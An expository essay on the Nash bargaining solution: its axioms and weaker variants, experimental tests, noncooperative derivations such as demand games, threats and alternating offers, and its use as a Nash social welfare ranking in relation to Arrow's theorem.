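William Thomson, quoted in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, gave the critics' case by asking why the compromise shouldn't move against a person when the lost options were mostly good for that person. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* objects to a different part of the independence axiom. Suppose a committee regards an equal outcome E and an unequal outcome U with a larger total as equally defensible, because it has no way to weigh equality against the total. Then a new outcome E′ becomes available that is better for everyone than E but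 has a smaller total than U. It would be sensible to keep U, add E′ and drop E. Independence forbids this because the committee had selected E alongside U, so if U is still selected after the new option is added, E must be too.

With this part of the axiom weakened, the remaining conditions lead to a family of rules called coarse Nash solutions. Each rule selects every outcome that no other feasible outcome clearly improves on. Like Nash's rule, it judges improvements by the changes in the logarithms of people's gains, but it may require more than a positive sum. One such rule counts a change as an improvement only if everyone gains or the product of their gains rises by more than a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 5, the rule selects every split in the 100-dollar example that gives the first person between about 54 and 78 dollars. This range includes the Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative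 utilitarian answers but not an equal split. The product is quite flat near its peak, so an arbitrator who is slightly unsure of the numbers has little reason to insist on 66.7.

Another rule in the family suits an arbitrator who doesn't know the right bargaining weights. If the arbitrator knows only that the first person's weight lies between ⅓ and ⅔, the rule keeps every split from 50 to 80 dollars, because moving from one of these splits to another lowers the weighted product for at least one possible weight. The weaker axioms therefore no longer give a single answer, but the paper proves that a coarse solution always includes the outcomes of some weighted Nash rule, and includes those of Nash's own rule if the solution treats everyone alike.

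### Would a rational arbitrator toss a coin?

*Rational Bargaining* criticises Nash's rule for requiring a coin toss when two people have equal claims to one indivisible object. An arbitrator who follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions values the toss at the average of the values of its two outcomes. The arbitrator could therefore be indifferent between the toss and handing the object to one person, but could not strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes.

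The paper turns this into two axioms for rules that can select several outcomes. If a rule selects an outcome when lotteries are impossible, it must still select that outcome when they become possible. If it selects two outcomes when lotteries are possible, it must also select every lottery between them. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies these axioms together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry, and a version of independence that applies only when removing options doesn't change the highest utility each person could get.

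The argument for two people starts with a problem without lotteries in which both best hopes are scaled to 1 and the only Pareto optimal outcomes are (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). By symmetry, the rule selects both. Once lotteries are allowed, the two new axioms require it to select the whole line between them, where the utilities add up to 1.25. In the 100-dollar example, the rescaled feasible set fits inside this larger one and touches that line only at (0.75, 0.5). The best hopes are the same in both problems, so by the weak form of independence the rule selects that point, which gives the first person 75 dollars.

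Most people would still want the coin toss. The paper suggests that people may enjoy being treated alike in public, that a coin is a handy way to break a tie, and that it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. It also suggests that a secret toss by an arbitrator known to be unbiased would probably have no value. The other view, which the paper acknowledges has a long history, is that fairness entitles each person to an equal chance, and that this should override the conditions for rational individual choice when one person decides for several.

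Relative utilitarianism also has problems in cases without a coin. If both people in the 100-dollar example value money linearly, every split has the same sum, so the rule accepts 100–0 as readily as 50–50. Adding an option with a slightly higher sum can then decide the outcome. The paper describes a dollar that an arbitrator may either divide or invest in a technology that gives one dollar to the second person for certain and one dollar to the first with some probability. If that probability is 1 percent, investing has a sum of 1.01 and every division has a sum of 1, so relative utilitarianism requires the arbitrator to invest, which leaves the first person with only a 1 percent chance of a dollar. Nash's rule, with lotteries allowed, gives the two people utilities of 0.5 and about 0.505. Anyone who wants equal consideration to be reflected in what people actually get will find the relative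 utilitarian result harder to accept here than in the case of a coin toss.

### The price of fearing risk

In the 100-dollar example, Nash's rule gives the second person 16.7 dollars less than an even split because their utility flattens out as they get more money. At 50 dollars each, moving one dollar to the first person raises that person's utility by 2 percent but lowers the second person's by only about 1 percent, because their utility is the square root of their money. The product of the utilities therefore keeps rising until the second person is down to 33.3 dollars, where a dollar changes each person's utility by about 1.5 percent. If the second person's utility is instead the fourth root of their money, the first person's share rises to 80 dollars.

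Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a bargainer does better when the opponent becomes more averse to risk, as Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 (reported by Kıbrıs).

This is plausible as a prediction, since a person who dreads leaving with nothing may well settle for less, but it is harder to defend as advice to an arbitrator. The second person's utility may flatten out because they are poor and the first few dollars pay for food. Many people would see that as a reason to give them more. Nash's theory never compares one person's utility with another's, so it can't be used to distinguish this case from simple nervousness. Nydegger and Owen remark that a dollar might mean more to a destitute person than a million to a billionaire. An arbitrator who believes this has relevant information that Nash's rule does not use.

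Nash's rule is also hard to apply in practice because people can easily hide their fear of risk and gain by doing so. If the arbitrator has to rely on what people report, the second person can claim to value money linearly and get 50 dollars instead of 33.3. Kıbrıs cites a result by Crawford and Varian that under Nash's rule each person does best to report the least risk-averse version of their preferences, whatever the other does. When the two are dividing a single good, both do so and end up with equal shares.

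### What people do in the laboratory

In the first direct test of the axioms, published in 1974, Nydegger and Owen had 60 male students bargain in pairs across a table. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it equally. Another ten pairs divided a dollar under a rule that one person could not get more than 60 cents. They also all split it equally, as independence requires, rather than 37.5 and 62.5 cents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one person and 1 cent each to the other. Scale invariance requires 30 chips each, for 60 and 30 cents, but all ten pairs chose 20 and 40 chips, which gave each person 40 cents.

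The results are remarkably uniform, but a habit of splitting money equally would explain all of them, including the apparent support for independence. The test also treats money as utility. A 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, described in their 1982 paper *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, removed that second problem. The players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a personal prize. Because each player could only win or not win, the chance of winning measures utility whatever the player's attitude to risk, and changing the size of a prize changes only the unit of utility.

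When the prizes were 1.25 and 3.75 dollars and both players knew this, the player with the smaller prize got on average 34.6 more tickets than the other player. Nash's rule predicts no difference, and equal expected winnings would require a difference of 50. When players knew only their own prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally. At first sight, people obey scale invariance as long as they can't compare payoffs.

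Roth and Malouf's later experiment undermined that reading. In 184 games, players divided chips worth money, and in some games giving one player another chip reduced the other's possible total by two. Both players could see this exchange rate even when neither knew what the other's chips were worth. In those games, scale invariance predicts 75 chips for one player and 37.5 for the other, but players who didn't know the value of each other's chips tended to take 50 each. When players knew that one's chips were worth 1 cent each and the other's 3 cents, most deals fell between equal chips and equal money. These results suggest that people tend to equalise quantities they can both see.

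Players don't usually choose equal chances of winning when that would lower one player's chance without raising the other's. In another game, the two players could have at most a 60 percent and a 30 percent chance of winning, and neither player's limit depended on what the other got. They settled on 60 and 30 in 17 of 19 trials, and on 30 each in only one.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, point out that such results challenge more than a single axiom. Game theorists had assumed that the structure of a game contains everything relevant to rational play. In the ticket games, the deals differ depending on whether the players know each other's prizes, even though the feasible set S and the disagreement point d stay the same. No rule that depends only on S and d can account for this, whichever axioms it satisfies.

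The broadest test is a more recent one, *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020). Its 210 participants, in Paris and Tokyo, bargained in pairs over how to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. Each pair had five minutes and could chat freely. The twelve versions of the game varied how many eggs each person's hens laid, how the eggs were taxed, and how many hens each person kept if they made no deal.

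About 86 percent of pairs reached an agreement, and 99 percent of those agreements used all the hens. This supports Pareto optimality only for those who made a deal, since the other 14 percent got none of the possible gain. In the symmetric version, 94 of 105 pairs agreed on equal shares. When one person's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common deal moved from 75 hens each to 50 for that person and 100 for the other. This again gave both the same money, which violates scale invariance. Taxes that left the usual deals possible had little effect, in line with independence. Taxes that made the old equal earnings impossible lowered the taxed person's earnings, in line with monotonicity. Some people accepted equal money when they would have earned more by walking away.

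Navarro and Veszteg also measured how far each rule's prediction was from the actual deals. Deal-me-out came closest, with an average distance of 11.7, compared with 15.2 for equal gains and 17.3 for both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Deal-me-out splits the money equally unless that leaves someone below their disagreement payoff, in which case that person gets exactly the disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. The main findings also held when 84 new participants bargained over plain tokens instead of hens.

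Scale invariance fares worst of Nash's axioms in all these experiments, but each test assumes that people care only about their own payoff. If someone dislikes getting less than the other person, their utility depends on both payoffs, so changing one person's prize alters the shape of the feasible set, not just its units. A defender of Nash can therefore keep scale invariance, but must then measure how much people care about equality before using the theory to predict how they will divide the money.

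## How offers, threats and delay can lead to Nash's point

The axioms describe the final bargain but not the haggling that leads to it. Nash wanted a theory of both. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Nash (1950) derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. Nash (1953) added threats in an article with the same title.

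The second approach treats every offer or threat as a move in a game, and the players can't rely on any promise that the rules don't enforce. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are each the best reply to the other. Economists call this approach the Nash program. According to Eric van Damme, a contributor to the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, its advantage is that people who disagree about whether a principle is reasonable can instead discuss whether the rules of a particular game fit the situation.

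### Simultaneous demands

In the 100-dollar example, the first person's utility is the number of dollars they receive, and the second person's is the square root of the number they receive. In Nash's demand game, both people name an amount at the same time. If the amounts add up to 100 dollars or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. If the second person asks for 10 dollars, the first can do no better than ask for 90, and vice versa. So 90–10 is an equilibrium, as is every other split that uses all the money. Two demands of 100 dollars are also an equilibrium, because neither person can gain by changing only their own demand.

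Nash escaped from this by blurring the edge of the feasible set. Suppose the two aren't quite sure how much money there is, so the chance p of being able to meet both demands falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the total passes 100 dollars. Let x and y be the demands. The first person wants to maximise x·p and the second √y·p. In any equilibrium with some chance of a deal,

p + x·p′ = 0 and p + 2y·p′ = 0

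where p′ is the change in p per extra dollar demanded. An extra dollar does the same damage to the chance of a deal whoever asks for it, so x = 2y. When the uncertainty is slight, the total is close to 100 dollars, and the demands approach Nash's 66.7 and 33.3.

The argument also works for other convex feasible sets. In equilibrium, a 1 percent increase in either person's demand lowers the chance of a deal by about 1 percent. If one demand rises by 1 percent and the other falls by 1 percent, the chance stays the same. So at the equilibrium point on the edge of the feasible set, a small percentage gain for one person requires an equal percentage loss for the other, which is the condition for the largest product.

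R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their book *Games and Decisions*, found this ingenious and mathematically sound but did not see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel (2020) quote them in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* and extend the argument by letting the chance of getting one's demand fall faster for one person than for the other. The game then leads to the split that maximizes a weighted product of the two people's gains. If both value money alike and the chance falls twice as fast for the first person, the first person gets a third of the money. Any efficient split that gives both people something can result from a suitable blur.

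Nash's version is more natural because both people share a doubt about what is available, whereas Duman and Trockel's version needs them to face different odds or disagree about the odds. But Duman and Trockel's result shows that the equal weights come from the kind of uncertainty Nash assumed.

Uncertainty about the other person's demand can also lead people to maximise Nash's product. Suppose each person thinks that the other's demand, measured in utility, is equally likely to be anything from zero to the most the other could get. The first person's demand for x dollars then succeeds with probability √(100 − x)/10, so the first person maximises x·√(100 − x), which is Nash's product. The second person maximises the same product. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, credits this result to Dan Anbar and Ehud Kalai and cites Roth's objection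 that it doesn't explain the beliefs. Nakayama replaces the assumption of equal likelihood with three conditions on the beliefs: they must lead to an efficient outcome, no other efficient outcome may look more probable, and tiny changes in the feasible set must leave them unchanged.

### Threats

In 1953 Nash added a stage before the demand game. Each person first commits to a threat, which they must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the demand game then leads to the Nash solution measured from that point.

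Bill and Jack's trade with money shows how this works. They have 18 dollars of gain to share, and Nash's solution gives them equal gains over the disagreement point. So Bill's payoff is

u₁ = 9 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Suppose Bill can commit to breaking some of Jack's things if they fail to agree, which would cost Jack 5 dollars and Bill 1 dollar. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −5), and they agree that Bill gets 11 dollars and Jack 7, so Bill doesn't break anything. The threat helps Bill because carrying it out would cost Jack more than it would cost Bill.

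Bill wants d₁ − d₂ as high as possible and Jack wants it as low as possible, so the choice of threats is a game of pure conflict. It is still a game of pure conflict when they can't transfer gains one for one, because on the Pareto optimal edge more for one always means less for the other. Nash proved that the threat game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

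All this depends on a mechanism that forces people to carry out their threats. Nash admitted that "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". Once the talks have failed, Bill has no reason to spend a dollar carrying out his threat. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960, with many examples, that real commitments are hard to make. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, adds that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one. Timing matters too, because a person who can make a final demand before the other does takes nearly everything.

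### Who gives way

In an older theory, the two sides move toward each other by making concessions. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for which side concedes next, and John Harsanyi connected it with Nash's solution.

Suppose the first person proposes a deal with gains (x₁, x₂) and the second proposes one with gains (y₁, y₂). Compared with accepting the other's proposal, the first person wins x₁ − y₁ by holding out if the other gives in, and loses y₁ if the talks collapse. The second wins y₂ − x₂ or loses x₂. The two ratios are

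r₁ = (x₁ − y₁)/y₁ and r₂ = (y₂ − x₂)/x₂

Each ratio is the highest odds of collapse at which holding out is still worthwhile. Under Zeuthen's rule, the person with the smaller ratio concedes. Adding 1 to both ratios shows that r₁ < r₂ exactly when x₁/y₁ < y₂/x₂, or

x₁x₂ < y₁y₂

So the side whose proposal has the smaller product gives way.

If the first person asks for 80 of the 100 dollars and the second for an even split, the ratios are 0.60 and 0.58, so the second person has to concede. If the second person then offers the first 52 dollars, the product for the second's proposal rises from 354 to 360. The product for the first person's proposal is 358, so the first person has to concede next. If each new proposal has a higher product than the other person's, the concessions lead to the split with the highest product, which gives the first person 66.7 dollars.

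The weak point is Zeuthen's rule, which Binmore calls obsolete because it assumes behaviour that a theory of bargaining ought to derive. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a version in which both people decide simultaneously whether to hold out. It has three equilibria, and Harsanyi needed extra principles of rationality to justify the one that the rule selects. In a related model by Vincent Crawford, people can back down from their demands, but they face a penalty whose size they don't know in advance. Talks can then end in impasse, and a larger penalty doesn't necessarily make impasse less likely.

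### Alternating offers

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two people take turns proposing a division. Ingolf Ståhl had studied similar games earlier. When one person makes an offer, the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later. The game needs neither binding threats nor a rule for conceding. It can go on forever, but both people are impatient, so a dollar received one period from now is worth only δ dollars to them today, where δ is below 1.

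The game still has many Nash equilibria, because a player can threaten to refuse anything below 90 cents of a dollar. Rubinstein excluded such threats by using Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires each strategy to be a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach.

A short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton shows that only one outcome is possible in such an equilibrium. For two people who value a dollar alike and are equally patient, let M be the most and m the least that a proposer can get in equilibrium. A responder who refuses an offer becomes the proposer one period later, which is worth at most δM and at least δm today. The responder therefore accepts anything above δM, so m ≥ 1 − δM, and never accepts less than δm, so M ≤ 1 − δm. Subtracting gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m), which is possible only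 if M = m. The proposer therefore gets 1/(1 + δ), and the responder accepts at once. The proposer gets about 52.6 cents if δ is 0.9 and 50.3 cents if δ is 0.99.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this game to Nash's product. Binmore later gave a short derivation. Let the two people discount the future at rates ρ₁ and ρ₂, so that a delay of length τ multiplies their utilities by e^(−ρ₁τ) and e^(−ρ₂τ). Endless disagreement gives both of them zero. The first person's equilibrium proposal gives utilities (v₁, v₂), and the second person's gives (w₁, w₂). Each proposer offers the other exactly what refusing and waiting would bring:

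v₂ = e^(−ρ₂τ) · w₂ and w₁ = e^(−ρ₁τ) · v₁

Raise the first equation to the power 1/ρ₂ and the second to the power 1/ρ₁. Both now contain the same factor, e^(−τ). Dividing one by the other removes it and leaves

v₁^(1/ρ₁) · v₂^(1/ρ₂) = w₁^(1/ρ₁) · w₂^(1/ρ₂)

So both proposals have the same weighted product. They lie on the edge of the feasible set, on either side of the point where that product is highest. As the time between offers shrinks, the two proposals close in on that point. When the exponents are scaled to add up to 1, the first person's bargaining weight is

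α = ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂)

The two people's discount rates determine the bargaining weights, which the axioms without symmetry leave open. If Bill discounts the future at 5 percent a year and Jack at 10 percent, Bill's weight is ⅔, which again gives him 12 of the 18 dollars. Both people bargain as well as anyone could, so Bill's advantage comes from his patience.

The utilities in this version describe attitudes to delay, which need not match the attitudes to risk that utilities describe in Nash's theory. In Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's second model, which is closer to Nash's, the two people don't mind delay, but after each refusal there is a probability q that an outside event ends the talks. The same steps now lead to the product with equal weights, and the disagreement point is what each person gets if the talks end this way. In the 100-dollar example, if q is 10 percent, the first person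 gets 70.1 dollars as proposer and 63.1 dollars as responder. If q is 1 percent, the amounts are 67.0 and 66.3 dollars, close to Nash's 66.7.

When the bargainers are impatient and talks may also break down, their weights are proportional to 1/(λ + ρ₁) and 1/(λ + ρ₂), where λ is the breakdown rate and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their discount rates. With Bill's and Jack's discount rates, a breakdown rate of 100 percent a year lowers Bill's weight from 0.67 to 0.51.

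These models also give some support to independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1953 Nash explained the axiom by saying that a proposed deal competes only with small modifications of itself. Van Damme points out that this happens in the alternating-offers game. When breakdown is unlikely, the two equilibrium proposals lie close together, and distant options do not affect them.

However, this result depends on the details of the model. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is possible in equilibrium. If each player instead loses a fixed sum per period rather than a percentage, the first proposer takes the whole dollar when their cost is lower than the other player's, and gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost when it is higher.

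Adding a third player also means the equilibrium is no longer unique. In an example by Shaked, three people take turns proposing, and any division can be an equilibrium if δ is at least ½. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) derives equal shares for any number of players from a different game, where all players choose at the same time how tough to be and toughness raises the risk of breakdown.

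Other procedures lead to other solutions. Hervé Moulin designed a game that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky point. The players first bid probabilities for the right to propose, and a referee later runs a lottery with the winning probability. Binmore finds these rules unnatural and asks who organised the game and what makes people obey the referee. In Rubinstein's game with very short delays, the players have little reason to break the rules, because they lose almost nothing by waiting their turn.

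### Strike pay or another job

A union and a firm that fail to agree can remain in dispute, with the workers living on strike pay, or part for good, with the workers taking other jobs. Labour economists traditionally use the incomes after parting as the disagreement point in Nash's formula. The alternating-offers model instead requires the incomes during the dispute. The outside job then matters only if it pays more than the deal the worker would get anyway.

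Suppose a worker and a firm together produce 100 dollars a day, are equally patient and value money in the same way. The firm earns nothing without the worker.

| Worker's alternatives, per day | Wage if the outside job is the disagreement point | Wage in the alternating-offers model |
|---|---|---|
| No outside job, no strike pay | 50 | 50 |
| Outside job at 40, no strike pay | 70 | 50 |
| Outside job at 60, no strike pay | 80 | 60 |
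| No outside job, strike pay of 20 | 50 | 60 |

A worker who can get 50 dollars by continuing to bargain won't leave for a job that pays 40, so the firm can ignore a threat to take it. If the outside job pays 60, the firm has to match it but has no reason to pay more. Strike pay works differently because it reduces what the worker loses with each day of waiting.

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions against each other. The alternating-offers prediction did well compared with the conventional one. This prediction has the same pattern as deal-me-out, the rule that came closest to the actual deals in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied patience, outside options, the risk of termination and who moved first. The data largely refuted the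 game-theoretic predictions, and many outcomes were inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicts. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between games where the predictions differed more, so the theory predicted differences between games better than it predicted behaviour within each game.

The outcome also depends on when people can leave. In the table, a person can leave only after refusing an offer, as in a bazaar. If a proposer can also leave after the other side refuses, as in a quick deal by telephone, the proposer can threaten to do so when making an offer. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared the two arrangements in the laboratory. In theory, the first proposer has much more power when proposers can also leave, and the results fit this prediction once Sloof allowed for a substantial number of players who dislike inequality.

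Income during a dispute can also depend on what the two sides do, such as whether workers strike or keep working during talks. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* represents this with a game that the two sides play in each period without a deal. If they are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including some with long delays, even though both sides are fully rational and know everything about each other.

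### What the players must know

Like Nash, Rubinstein assumed that the players know each other's preferences, so the first offer in his model is accepted. Real strikes and stalled negotiations suggest that people often lack this knowledge.

When bargainers know things about themselves that others don't, a refusal also carries information. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, people can choose how long to wait before making a counter-offer. Suppose the first person loses 2 cents for each day that a dollar remains undivided, while the second loses either 10 cents or 1 cent a day and only the second knows which. If the first person thinks the high cost is likely enough, they demand the whole dollar. A second person with the high cost accepts, but one with the low cost refuses, waits ten days and then offers the first person nothing, which the first accepts. The wait convinces the first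 person that the second has the low cost, because waiting that long would have cost a high-cost person the whole dollar. This outcome depends on particular assumptions about how people interpret delay. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that without such assumptions, games of this kind usually have very many equilibria.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no bargaining procedure that both would willingly join can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Their theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent and that no outsider subsidises the trade.

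Suppose both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar. The best possible procedure then leads to a trade only if the buyer values the good at least 25 cents more than the seller does. The buyer and seller can achieve this by each naming a price at the same time and trading at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A buyer who values the good at 60 cents bids about 48, and a seller who values it at 50 cents asks about 58, so they miss a trade worth 10 cents. On average, about 44 percent of worthwhile trades fail, which loses 16 percent of the possible gains. Nash's solution would include all of those trades.

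## The product as a measure of social welfare

In a negotiation, anyone can refuse a deal, so nobody ends up below the disagreement point, and a theory only has to pick out one agreement. But when a government compares two health budgets or two sites for a hospital, each option leaves some people worse off than the other would, and nobody has a veto. The government needs a ranking that covers every pair of outcomes and contains no cycles. The obvious extension of Nash's rule is to rank outcomes by their Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities measured from a stated zero.

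Nash's reasons concerned bargainers, so an official who ranks outcomes for other people needs different ones, based on fairness or on what anyone can know about other people's utilities. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin (2002) writes that such rankings assume only the utilities people end up with matter, not how those utilities came about. Moulin applies this assumption mainly to small problems, such as where to put a post office, in which the problem itself suggests what utility should measure.

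### Where the logarithm comes from

If a decision leaves some people exactly as well off either way, it seems reasonable to ignore them, however well or badly off they are. Moulin calls this independence of unconcerned agents. With three or more people, any continuous ranking that has this property, treats everyone alike and counts each person's increase in utility as an improvement must come from a sum

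W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + ⋯ + g(uₙ)

with the same increasing function g for everyone.

Now require that a change in one person's units leave the ranking as it was. Take the outcomes (a, b) and (b, a) for two people, with everyone else's utility fixed. They have the same sum. If the first person's numbers are multiplied by k, the outcomes become (ka, b) and (kb, a), which must still tie:

g(ka) + g(b) = g(kb) + g(a)

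So g(ka) − g(a) = g(kb) − g(b), which means that multiplying any utility by k adds the same amount to g. Setting b = 1 gives g(ka) = g(k) + g(a) − g(1). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are g(u) = c·log u + d, with c > 0, and neither c nor d affects the ranking. Welfare is therefore the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which gives the same ranking as their product.

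The same ties follow without assuming a sum. If a ranking treats two people alike, (1, 2) ties with (2, 1). Multiplying the first person's numbers by 10 and the second's by 20 turns these outcomes into (10, 40) and (20, 20). If the ranking also ignores individual units, it must tie these two as well. The product does, because it equals 400 for both. Moulin reports that the product is the only collective utility function that ignores individual units, even among functions that do not ignore unconcerned people.

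### Between the total and the worst-off

Moving from (10, 40) to (20, 20) doubles one person's utility and halves the other's, so the product stays at 400 and the Nash welfare function ranks the two outcomes equally. Someone who thinks the two people's units are comparable may see no reason to rank them equally. A utilitarian would prefer (10, 40) because the total is 50 rather than 40, while someone who looks only at the worst-off person would prefer (20, 20) because the lowest utility is 20 rather than 10.

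Suppose that only a change in everyone's units at once, such as from dollars to cents, must leave the ranking as it was. Moulin shows that the possible functions g then form a single family, which economists usually write as

g(u) = u^(1 − a)/(1 − a), or log u when a = 1

An extra unit of utility for a person at u adds about u^(−a) to welfare. When a is 0, the unit counts the same for everybody. When a is 1, it counts four times as much for a person at 10 as for a person at 40, and when a is 2, sixteen times as much. The logarithm is the a = 1 case because (u^(1 − a) − 1)/(1 − a) approaches log u as a approaches 1, and subtracting a constant does not affect the ranking. Negative values of a would favour inequality, so Moulin excludes them by requiring that welfare never fall when a transfer of utility narrows the gap between two people.

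| a | Welfare of (10, 40) | Welfare of (20, 20) | Lowest acceptable utility for the second person if the first rises from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| ½ | 18.97 | 17.89 | 25.1 |
| 1 (product) | 5.99 | 5.99 | 20 |
| 2 | −0.125 | −0.1 | 13.3 |
| No upper limit (worst-off) | 10 | 20 | 10 |

As a grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. Engineers use the same family to set data rates in networks.

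Moulin illustrates the differences with people who share a radio in a fitness room. Say there are twenty of them, and each likes exactly one of five stations, which have 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 fans. A person's utility is the share of time their station is on. The sum is highest if the most popular station plays all day, while leximin gives each station a fifth of the time. The product is highest when the stations get 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent of the time, as if each person controlled the radio for a twentieth of the time.

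The product also differs from the sum in how it treats chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a planner who maximises expected social welfare and respects everyone's preferences about risky prospects must use a weighted sum of utilities. Someone who ranks lotteries by the product of people's expected utilities breaks the first condition. The coin toss for a single object, discussed earlier, then has a welfare of ¼, while each of its results has a welfare of 0. Peter Diamond defended such tosses against Harsanyi in 1967 because they give both people the same prospects. The philosopher John Broome made a further point, which the product does not capture. A toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives the same prospects as the first toss and also guarantees an equal result, so it seems better still, but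 its welfare is also ¼.

### A way around Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more outcomes, no method can turn every possible combination of people's rankings into a social ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if everyone prefers x to y, society must too. Second, the social ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, nobody may be a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail. The second condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Nash's axiom of the same name.

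Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with utilities does not avoid Arrow's result if each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Suppose someone's utility is 20 for x and 10 for y. Changing the zero and unit can turn these numbers into 1 and 0, 1,000 and 999, or any other pair in which x has the higher number. The two numbers therefore show only that this person prefers x to y, which a ranking already shows.

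If the zero is fixed, the ratio of 20 to 10 stays the same under every change of unit. The product's ranking depends only on such ratios, since x has a higher product than y exactly when the ratios uᵢ(x)/uᵢ(y) multiply to more than 1. It therefore does not require comparing one person's units with another's. The sum does require comparable units, but its ranking does not depend on where each person's zero lies.

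Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura (1979) turned this idea into a theorem in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They assumed that there is a state x₀ that is one of the worst imaginable for everyone, and they measured each person's utility, derived from choices between lotteries, from there. They then imposed four conditions. Society prefers whatever everyone prefers. Names do not matter. Small changes in preferences do not cause jumps in the ranking. Lastly, the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's preferences among those outcomes, the worst state and lotteries over them, regardless of what the outcomes are. The only ranking that meets all four conditions is the one given by

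log(u₁(x) − u₁(x₀)) + ⋯ + log(uₙ(x) − uₙ(x₀))

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts this approach with Harsanyi's, which rests on the idea that people's utilities can be meaningfully compared.

When two people disagree, the product favours whoever would accept the greater risk of the worst state to get their preferred policy, much as Zeuthen's rule does in bargaining. Suppose Bill would accept up to a 2 percent risk of the worst state to get policy x instead of y, and Jack would accept up to a 1 percent risk to get y instead of x. Moving from y to x multiplies Bill's utility by 1/0.98 and Jack's by 0.99, so the product rises by about 1 percent and x ranks higher.

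The escape from Arrow's theorem works only if everyone's utility is positive. Suppose a ranking treats two people alike, does not depend on the units of their utilities, and allows negative utilities. Then (1, −1) ties with (−1, 1). Doubling the first person's numbers shows that (2, −1) ties with (−2, 1), which ties with (1, −2) because the ranking treats the two people alike. But both people are better off at (2, −1) than at (1, −2). Nebel proves a general version for any number of people in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, and reports a theorem of Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark that adding continuity leaves only dictatorship.

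Nebel also reports Sen's 1977 criticism of the invariance conditions themselves. If the first person's utility doubles in both outcomes, from 10 to 20 in one and from 20 to 40 in the other, either the units have changed or that person is really twice as well off. In both cases, Nash welfare ranks the two outcomes as it did before. Ignoring a change of units is harmless, but it does not follow that a real doubling of someone's welfare should make no difference to the ranking. A defender of the product can answer that an official who cannot compare units has no way to use the difference between the two cases, though this concerns what officials know rather than which outcome is better.

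### Where to put zero

The tie between (10, 40) and (20, 20) depends on where the zero is set. If both people's zeros are 5 units lower, the outcomes become (15, 45) and (25, 25), with products of 675 and 625, so the unequal outcome ranks higher. If the zeros are 5 units higher, the products are 175 and 225, and the equal outcome ranks higher. With a zero far below every outcome, the ranking approaches the ranking by sum. With a zero at 10, the unequal outcome has a product of 0. Moving the zero can therefore affect the ranking as much as changing a.

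Moulin gives two natural zeros of utility for choosing where to put a public facility. Suppose two people want a swimming pool near their homes on a one-kilometre street. One lives at the west end and the other in the middle. If zero utility means the pool is a kilometre from home, the product is highest with the pool halfway between them. If it means the pool is as far from home as the street allows, the second person's zero is only 500 metres, and the product is highest with the pool at that person's door. The two people's distances from the pool add up to 500 metres at both sites, so the sum of utilities ranks the sites equally under either zero.

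People also have a reason to argue about the zero, since Moulin notes that under the product a person always gains by raising their own, for example by persuading the official that a pool 500 metres away is as bad as no pool. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) suggest measuring gains or losses from people's starting positions if these are very different. But this treats the starting positions as fair, which may itself be in dispute. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) points out that many decision problems have no stated disagreement point, though one can assign utilities to doing nothing much as to any other option.

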